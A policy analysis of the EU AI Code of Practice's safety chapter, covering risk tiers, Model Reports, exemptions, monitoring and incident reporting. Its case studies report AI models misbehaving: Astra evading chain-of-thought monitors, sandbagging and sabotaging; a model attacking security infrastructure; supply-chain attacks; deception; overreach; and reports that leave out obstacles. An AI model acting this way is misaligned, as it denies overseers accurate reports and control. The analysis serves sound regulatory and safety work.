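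The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with the Code. The table gives the main differences. Meta has refused to sign the Code but is a useful comparison.

| Provider and date of framework | Levels | What the company does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | Needs sufficient safeguards before release, and at Critical also during development | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
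| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI Safety Levels, each with its own set of safeguards | Strengthens security and release safeguards as the level rises | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, before the decision goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds | Prepares a response plan and shares relevant information with governments | Internal councils approve the plan, according to an earlier version |
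| Meta, July 2025 | Risk thresholds | Approves the release, orders more tests or halts it | A leadership team whose members the framework does not identify |
| xAI, August 2025 | Thresholds linked to benchmarks | Can limit some functions to trusted users or shut systems down temporarily | Not defined |

A customer or regulator can't use these levels to compare two companies' models, because nothing in these documents shows whether a model that OpenAI rates as High would need the third of Anthropic's safety levels. xAI's benchmark scores look easiest to check, but xAI also argues in its framework that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, but it doesn't rule out weighing them either. A signatory that relied on benefits would have to explain how doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

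Some frameworks, including Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, also take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though AiNews reports that OpenAI would still keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

A sensible argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already use an equally capable model, holding back a second one prevents little harm. Suppose a rival's release has raised expected yearly losses in the hospital example from EUR 200 million to EUR 400 million, and the provider's model would raise them to EUR 450 million. The provider's model would add only EUR 50 million, so it would meet the limit without any safeguards.

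But every provider can reason the same way. Ten releases that each add EUR 50 million a year would together add EUR 500 million, even though none breached its developer's limit. A promise to stay above the industry norm also protects people less if the norm falls. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can't proceed with a risk it has judged unacceptable just because a competitor did, though it can use the competitor's release as evidence of how much risk its own model adds.

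### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, about seven months after the company released the first model it treated as High.

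A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that were still unknown. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to get from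 an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI had classified the model as Critical, so it needed safeguards against both criminals and the model's own unauthorised actions. It paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and did not restart the largest paused run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

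That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Refusals alone would not have been enough for a model this capable, but OpenAI reduces the danger further by using separate classifiers to detect harmful requests and applying stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, and defenders were to get wider access later. OpenAI acknowledged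 that the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

OpenAI also disclosed evidence that weakens its case. One of its safeguards is software that reads the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage. So the capability tests may understate what Astra can do, and the monitoring may miss some of what it does. The Code's safety margin has to allow for both problems, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for the margin in either of its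 two posts.

OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both results can be correct because the tests differ, but AISI's result is independent of the company and suggests that OpenAI's own tests gave too favourable a picture of at least one kind of behaviour.

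Measure 4.2 lists restricting access as a response, so this part of the decision fits the Code well. The tiers fit less well because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical. The full Framework that OpenAI uses under the Code may contain a higher tier. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

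### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decisions that followed

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jasper Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

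OpenAI's stated reasons for this decision concerned the model's propensities, whereas GPT-6 Astra was restricted mainly because of its capabilities. The Code requires providers to define tiers by capability but makes including propensities optional. A framework that met only the Code's minimum requirements might therefore have had no tier that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra's release, even though OpenAI thought releasing it was unsafe.

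OpenAI did not publish a required score for the model, so outsiders can't check whether later models met the same standard. In November the company released three more models, all of which it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

The first was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that only a small group of vetted customers could use it. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The main safeguard for such a model is choosing who can use it, since refusing to help with attacks would defeat its purpose.

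GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra has a related fault. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), both new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak in early tests. The reporting fault may well be milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without a published standard.

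OpenAI responded by making the new models refuse more high-risk requests, which makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. The company also limited the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller, separately approved group, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems.

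These models also show that a rating scale can't separate models that have reached its top level. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have the same rating, but in an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could add a higher level, as thezvi suggests. The testing firm Irregular has 15 very hard challenges against fully protected targets that no model has solved, and solving some of them could be the threshold for the new level.

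### Who makes the decision

The person who wants to release a model is often the person who knows it best. Commitment 8 tries to stop that person from being the only judge of its risks. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities, and a provider can presume that it complies if it assigns them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
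- **Ownership**, meaning the day-to-day management of the risks, goes to executives who run the business that creates them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

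Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Examples include letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities.

The measure does not specify who takes the final decision or whether the chief risk officer can block a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret the commitment and concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the text, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

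Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. According to the Future of Life Institute, a board committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. This resembles the Code's model, although the advisers can't stop a release themselves. The institute found no oversight body or audit function in xAI's framework of August 2025. On that description, the framework lacked two of the four responsibilities, although xAI has signed the chapter that requires them.

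A good structure matters most when a delay is expensive. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before its rival Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A risk officer who recommended another month of tests in those circumstances would face pressure, although the timing does not show that money influenced OpenAI's decision.

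### Should providers set their own limits?

Even a careful internal process applies a standard that the company chose. The Dukakis Institute raises this objection to Astra's rating, calling it "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It credits the company with unusually good disclosure but wants a public registry of models that have crossed significant capability thresholds. Jasper Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision.

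The Code requires a provider to justify its tiers and criteria by explaining how they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A provider therefore could not simply call a risk "moderate" and release the model, and it would struggle to defend a limit that it raised the week before a launch. The AI Office receives the explanation, so it has specific claims to challenge.

But the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so it gives no standard for judging a justification. One provider could defend a limit of EUR 120 million a year and another a limit of EUR 1 billion, each with consistent reasoning. The people who would bear the losses, such as patients at the hospital, have no part in either choice. The provider earns the revenue from a release and would usually bear only a small part of the harm.

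Nuclear power and aviation separate these roles more clearly. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors. Under one of them, the risk that someone living near a plant dies promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. Under European and American certification guidance for large aircraft, each type of failure that would cause a catastrophic crash should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or once a century for a fleet that flies ten million hours a year. Companies do much of the analysis in both industries, but a public body sets the standard and must approve the reactor or aircraft design before it enters service.

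AI providers can't copy these numbers directly. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and study decades of failures, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Much of the risk also comes from people who misuse the model, and they change their methods. A public limit of EUR 120 million would be hard to enforce while experts' estimates can differ tenfold, because a company could choose the method that produced the lowest figure.

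The comparison is still useful, because how much harm is acceptable is a political question as well as a technical one. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the neighbours should accept. The same is true of AI companies. Only a public body could limit the combined risk from all providers, since each company's criteria cover only its own models.

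A public body could start by defining common tiers for all providers. For instance, the AI Office might define a cyber tier by whether a model can complete an agreed set of attacks without help, and specify the minimum safeguards and evidence for any model that reaches it. Ratings from different companies would then mean the same thing. A provider could still set stricter rules, but it could not relax the minimum because a competitor had done so.

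Common tiers would have drawbacks. Models would soon solve the chosen tests, as they have solved AISI's basic cyber tasks, and companies might train their models to do well on the safety tests without making them safer. A public body would need expert staff and the power to revise the tiers within months, because OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. The body could also set the minimum too low, and companies might then treat that minimum as sufficient.

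The case for common tiers is stronger than the case for a single public loss limit, at least until risk estimates improve. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows that a company's own standard can stop a release, but common tiers are still needed because the company can change that standard before its next release.

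## How the assessment is documented

A provider that judges a model's risks acceptable must also show how it reached that judgement. The Code divides this evidence among several documents with different contents, readers and deadlines.

| Document | What it contains | Who reads it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The provider's standing method, including its test schedule, risk tiers, acceptance criteria and division of responsibilities | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of confirmation |
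| Model Report | The assessment of one model and the reasons for accepting its risks | AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider files an interim report |
| Supporting records | Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, known integrations, tests and safeguards | AI Office, on request | Kept for at least 10 years after release |
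| Public summary | Shortened versions of the Framework and Model Report | Anyone | No fixed date, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

A provider "confirms" a Framework when everyone who must approve it under the company's own rules has done so. This must happen at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the AI Office should have the Framework for about a week before release.

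A provider may send the Model Report to the AI Office on the day of release, or up to three weeks later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. A provider that sends it later must send an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for accepting the risks and describes any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The AI Office may therefore read the provider's conclusion when people are already using the model, and see the evidence only later. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

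The ten-year rule clearly covers the detailed descriptions in the table, but it may not cover the provider's records of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The Code requires these records too, but lists them separately and sets no clear period for keeping them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies, applies the ten years only to the detailed descriptions. On that reading, an investigator in 2035 might find the results of a worrying test but no record of why the company still released the model.

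Providers have a legal reason to keep good records. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from model providers under Article 91 of the AI Act. Providers risk fines if they supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

### What a template can and can't supply

METR wrote its template from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, and anyone may copy it. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from the Code, which come from California's AI transparency law, and which come from neither.

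Some parts are ready to use. For example, the August version includes a cyber tier for models that can succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template also suggests light tests each time effective training compute doubles, and before the company gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it.

The August version of the template leaves the hardest parts blank. It has no tier for harmful manipulation. It has empty spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the company's forecast of when its models will pass the next tier. The company also has to write its own justification for the timing of its tests. No template could fill in these parts, because they require evidence about a particular company's models.

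In the November version, METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art and doesn't believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework. A company that copied the template and added a few numbers would have the right headings but probably wouldn't meet this requirement.

### Inside the Model Report

Five measures set out the contents of the Model Report:

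- **Measure 7.1** covers the model itself: its design and training, its abilities and tendencies, its different versions and how people use it. The provider must also explain how it intends the model to behave.
- **Measure 7.2** covers the reasons for going ahead.
- **Measure 7.3** covers the assessment, the safeguards and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.
- **Measure 7.4** covers reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. A provider that used no outside evaluator must justify this.
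- **Measure 7.5** covers developments that could change systemic risk more widely, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

The description of intended behaviour, often called a model specification, must state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the principles must be, or which prompt to supply if a model has several.

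The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues in its policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether the safeguards are appropriate, so it should include any intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, such as limits on how far the model may act on its own. To find omissions, GovAI suggests comparing the specification with the company's advertisements, its Framework and the tests in the Model Report. For example, if a company advertises a model that can run a firm's accounts unattended, but its specification doesn't mention limits on autonomy, the AI Office could ask about the omission.

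Smaller companies may give less detail. A provider may also cover several models in one report if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

### Recording how a test was done

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. For example, a model that completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks on the first attempt is more reliable than one that needs up to five attempts per task to reach the same score.

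Samwald and colleagues require the Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, the provider must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and what it did to draw out the model's full abilities. A useful description of that last step would include how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how much computing power the testers allowed and whether they switched off its safeguards. Under METR's template, for instance, testers run AI agents until their performance levels off or the cost matches a skilled person's pay for the same task. Recording which of these conditions ended the test would show whether the model might have done better with more time.

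The provider must also compare the scores with human results where it has them, and across model versions and test settings. A score of 45% on a virology exam would be alarming if specialists averaged 22%, even though it sounds low on its own. The comparison also needs to include the specialists' test conditions, because the model would look better against specialists who had ten minutes and no reference books than against specialists who had a day and a library.

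For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must contain at least five random samples of what the testers gave the model and what it did. The samples let the AI Office check that the scoring makes sense, and random selection stops the provider from choosing flattering examples. The samples are much less useful for finding rare behaviour. The lowest and highest rates of attempted cheating in AISI's study were 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. At those rates, five random runs would include an attempt only 33% and 53% of the time. If a model does something in 1% of runs, the AI Office would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

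The Code partly addresses this problem. The provider must add any individual run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and must supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. But the provider can only add runs whose behaviour it has noticed, and the AI Office may not know that it needs to ask. Both requirements could work better if the provider reported how many runs it inspected and how it inspected them.

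### How the Model Report records the remaining risk

The provider records residual risk in the Model Report, though not in a section with that title, by comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must justify accepting the remaining risk, give details of the safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced that decision.

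The earlier hospital example can illustrate such an entry. All the figures are invented, and the provider has already run the additional tests that narrowed its estimate of the safeguards' effect to between 55% and 65%.

| Part of the entry | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the model to lock a regional hospital's records and demand a ransom. |
| Capability tier | The model has reached tier 2 (it can attack an undefended hospital network). It has not reached tier 3 (it can do so against active defenders). |
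| Test | 50 runs on a simulated network, with safeguards off, standard hacking tools and 24 hours per run. A run succeeds only if the model locks both the records and the backups. The model succeeded in 31 runs, and professional testers succeeded in 6 of 10. Five random runs follow in an annex. |
| Assumptions | Criminals make 300 attempts a year. About 3% succeed (plausible range 2% to 5%), and each success causes EUR 50 million of harm. Attackers can use the model only through the provider's servers. |
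| Added yearly loss, fully elicited | EUR 250 million |
| Added yearly loss, with safeguards | EUR 100 million (range EUR 87.5 million to EUR 112.5 million) |
| Reasons for proceeding | All tier 2 safeguards are in place. The top of the range is EUR 7.5 million below the provider's limit of EUR 120 million. |
| The justification lapses if | More than 3.1% of attempts succeed, attackers make more than 311 attempts a year, safeguards remove less than 52% of the added loss, or the model reaches tier 3. |

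Each lapse condition covers a single change on its own. The first two assume that the safeguards remove only 55% of the added loss, the bottom of their range.

This entry contains enough detail for a reader to find its main weakness, which is that the margin allows for uncertainty about the safeguards but almost none about how often attacks succeed. The justification fails if more than 3.1% of attacks succeed, but the provider's plausible range goes up to 5%. At 5%, the model would add EUR 550 million a year before safeguards. If the safeguards removed 55% of that, EUR 247.5 million would remain, about twice the limit.

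The AI Office could reasonably ask the provider to show why a success rate of 5% is unlikely, to strengthen its safeguards, or to restrict access to the model.

Lapse conditions are useful only if someone can tell when they have been met. The provider can retest its safeguards every month, but it can't directly count attacks on hospitals. For that condition it needs a data source, such as figures from a national cybersecurity agency, and the entry should name the source.

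### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can skip some of the work if its new model is no riskier than an older one that qualifies as what the Code calls a "safe reference model". The older model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the older model to make the comparison, and have no reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

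For a given systemic risk, the new model must then pass three tests:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is.

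A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is the obvious candidate. It might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence if, for example, the company gave it better coding tools.

The provider doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a risk that qualifies, either before release or during later monitoring. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The provider must still produce the full Model Report and explain in it how the new model and the reference model meet the criteria.

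METR's August template goes further and would also let the developer run lighter internal tests. The Code doesn't explicitly exempt developers in this way, although it does refer to "reduced" parts of the assessment.

The exemption saves effort when another full assessment would probably reveal little, but a provider could deliberately apply it too broadly in several ways.

A saturated benchmark can hide improvements in capability. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher, however much better it is at hacking. OpenAI's harder test on browser flaws showed a difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but a provider that used only ExploitBench could report them as equally capable. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this, as long as someone checks which benchmarks the provider chose.

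A provider could also dismiss a gain as noise when the benchmark is small. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the next solves 65, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with no improvement or with a large one. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, so the provider should treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution.

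Small gains can also add up. Suppose a provider treats a two-point gain as negligible and compares each new model with the one before. After five steps, the latest model could score ten points more than the first, which may be the only one that outside evaluators tested. The Code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, but it isn't clear whether an assessment with some parts waived counts. The AI Office could close this loophole by requiring providers to compare every new model with one that outsiders have evaluated.

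The third test covers only differences the provider knows about or could reasonably foresee. GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than its predecessors, and a capability benchmark might not have revealed that. A provider that doesn't test for changes in behaviour is less likely to find a reason its model doesn't qualify.

The rule on public summaries is also loosely worded. A model qualifies for one risk at a time, but the Code waives the summary for any "similarly safe or safer model" without specifying that the model must qualify for every risk. A provider whose model qualifies for only one risk could claim that it may withhold the whole summary. That reading would defeat the rule's purpose, and under the chapter's recitals, signatories should interpret the rule in light of that purpose.

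If a reference model loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless the provider has reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

### What companies already publish

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a comparison of industry practice with the Code's safety and security measures. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the measures. The Code therefore built largely on practices some companies already claimed to follow. But the researchers did not assess compliance, and a relevant passage doesn't show that a company met the Code's standard or kept its promise.

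Companies mostly publish this information in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests at release, and in separate risk reports. These documents can be frank about problems a regulator would want to know about. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR quotes, disclosed that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested, which made some results harder to interpret. In a pilot report on sabotage risk from the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring for misuse such as bioweapons development did not cover all internal use.

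OpenAI's public account of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also contained much of what a Model Report needs, including evidence that weakened the company's own case. OpenAI gave less detail about the release decision. It reported how often Astra refused a set of jailbreaks, but not how low that rate would have had to be for it to cancel the release.

The published version of a Framework can also leave readers unsure what the full version contains. For example, only OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether OpenAI's full Framework has a cyber tier above Critical, the level Astra has already reached.

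These gaps result partly from how the Code developed. According to the change log in METR's template, the final version reduced the third draft's public transparency requirements and added detail to the Model Reports, which go to the regulator.

The remaining duty to publish is weak because it applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A broad reading of this condition fits the chapter better, since the recitals stress cooperation with downstream companies, researchers and civil society. Publication is then often necessary, because companies that build on a model need to know its dangers and outside researchers may find mistakes that the AI Office missed. A narrow reading would rarely require publication, because the AI Office already has the full report, but the provider of a model as capable as Astra would struggle to argue that nobody else needed a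 summary.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, and a report when they release a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The Code also lets a provider remove such details from its summaries, but doesn't require it to indicate what is missing.

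California's law requires less in other ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer would not have to assess discrimination in hiring. The law requires summaries, whereas the Code requires a justified margin, samples from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

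SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. METR's November template includes an outline for such a report, covering which teams can use unreleased models, how much of the company's computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, and which critical tasks depend on the models. METR suggests sending the same report to the AI Office. The Code does not require a quarterly report of this kind, but Model Reports must describe how the provider uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models.

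New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it also requires them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

A company that operates in both the EU and the United States could write one detailed report and produce the public versions from it. The American laws might then give Europeans more information than the Code does, because Europeans can also read a report published on a Californian website.

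### Confidentiality and outside checks

There are good reasons to keep parts of a Model Report secret. A full record of how testers defeated a safeguard could help attackers do the same, and some test answers could help someone make a weapon. The six-month development plan would be valuable to competitors. A company may also describe its doubts more openly if only the regulator will read the report, and not journalists or lawyers who might sue the company. The AI Act requires the AI Office to protect confidential information it receives.

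But secrecy means that one office alone has to spot unrealistic assumptions, unsuitable benchmarks and missing tests in reports on very complicated products, often after the products have been released. The platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act show how outside readers can help. ECNL could explain why X's claim of 99% accuracy was unfounded only because X had published both the claim and the appeals figures it was based on. But publication did not make the later reports much better, so it can't replace a regulator that demands improvements.

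Independent testing is another check. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced less favourable results than OpenAI's own, and readers could compare the two because both were public. Under the Code, outside evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements.

Members of the public who suspect that a company's summary is misleading have few formal options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties. Employees and contractors can report a provider anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Patients and independent researchers can't use either channel unless they also belong to one of those groups.

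Providers can resolve most of the tension by separating information that could help an attacker from information that explains the decision. In the specimen entry, the provider should keep the recordings of the test runs confidential. It could publish the scenario, the human comparison, the estimated losses, the limit and the lapse conditions without giving criminals much help, and a hospital or researcher would need these to challenge the decision.

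Signatories could agree on a common format for public summaries through the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs this group, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. A standard format would make it easier to compare providers and to notice when one leaves out the safety margin.

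## Monitoring, outside evaluation and enforcement

A Model Report describes what a provider knew when it finished writing the report. Customers then connect the model to new tools, attackers find new jailbreaks, and the provider may train the model further. Any of these changes can undermine the reasons for accepting a risk, so the Code requires the provider to keep checking those reasons for as long as it offers the model.

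### Watching the model after release

Under Measure 3.5, the provider gathers information about the model's capabilities, behavior and effects to find out whether a risk the provider accepted might now be unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods. Some, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), depend on other people noticing a problem. In others, the provider searches its own logs, public forums or known malware for signs of misuse. A provider that builds products on its own model must monitor the model in those products, so OpenAI has to monitor how its models behave in ChatGPT.

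Counting actual harm is a slow way to detect a change in risk. In the specimen Model Report entry on hospitals, the provider assumed 300 attempted attacks a year, of which 3%, or nine, succeed. At that rate, 15 or more attacks would succeed in about 4% of years, so 15 would be a reasonable alarm level. If the success rate rose to 5%, an average year would have 15 successes, and the count would reach 15 in only about half of all years. The provider could therefore easily go a whole year without noticing that its justification no longer held. A sudden rise in blocked requests, or a working jailbreak for sale on a forum, is weaker evidence of harm but can appear much sooner.

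### When the provider must reopen its assessment

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the lapse conditions in the Model Report has come true
- the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or new tools
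- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

Because incidents with similar models count, one company's accident can oblige its competitors to look at their own models again.

If the provider changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the changed model. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" for the update, which the Code doesn't define. During that time, Measure 4.2 still requires the provider to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary if it considers the risk unacceptable. The provider must give the AI Office the updated report, with a list of changes, within five business days of final approval.

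The provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for any of its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. At the current pace of releases, this rule may matter less than the event-based ones. OpenAI's first six-monthly update on GPT-6 Astra would be due in March 2027, but the company released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

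The provider must review the Framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt it. The provider checks whether its method still suits its models and whether it has followed that method.

### Reporting serious incidents

When a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm, the provider must send the AI Office an initial report by a deadline that depends on the type of harm.

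| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

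The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a data breach, so the order doesn't follow the severity of the harm. A likely reason is that a power grid failure or an ongoing attack can still spread, so the authorities need to know quickly.

The initial report covers what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved, and what the provider has done or recommends that the authorities do in response. The analysis of root causes can come later. The provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It must keep the records for at least five years. Under the chapter's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make providers less reluctant to report.

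The deadlines have a weakness because they start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company with poor monitoring might discover a breach three months after it happened and still meet the deadline, when a company with good monitoring might have discovered it the same day and had to report it that week. The AI Office should therefore look at how long discovery took as well as how quickly the company reported.

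### Independent evaluators

The Code requires outside evaluation both before and after release. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 allows only two exemptions from the evaluation before release, one for models similar to a safe reference model and one for providers that can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

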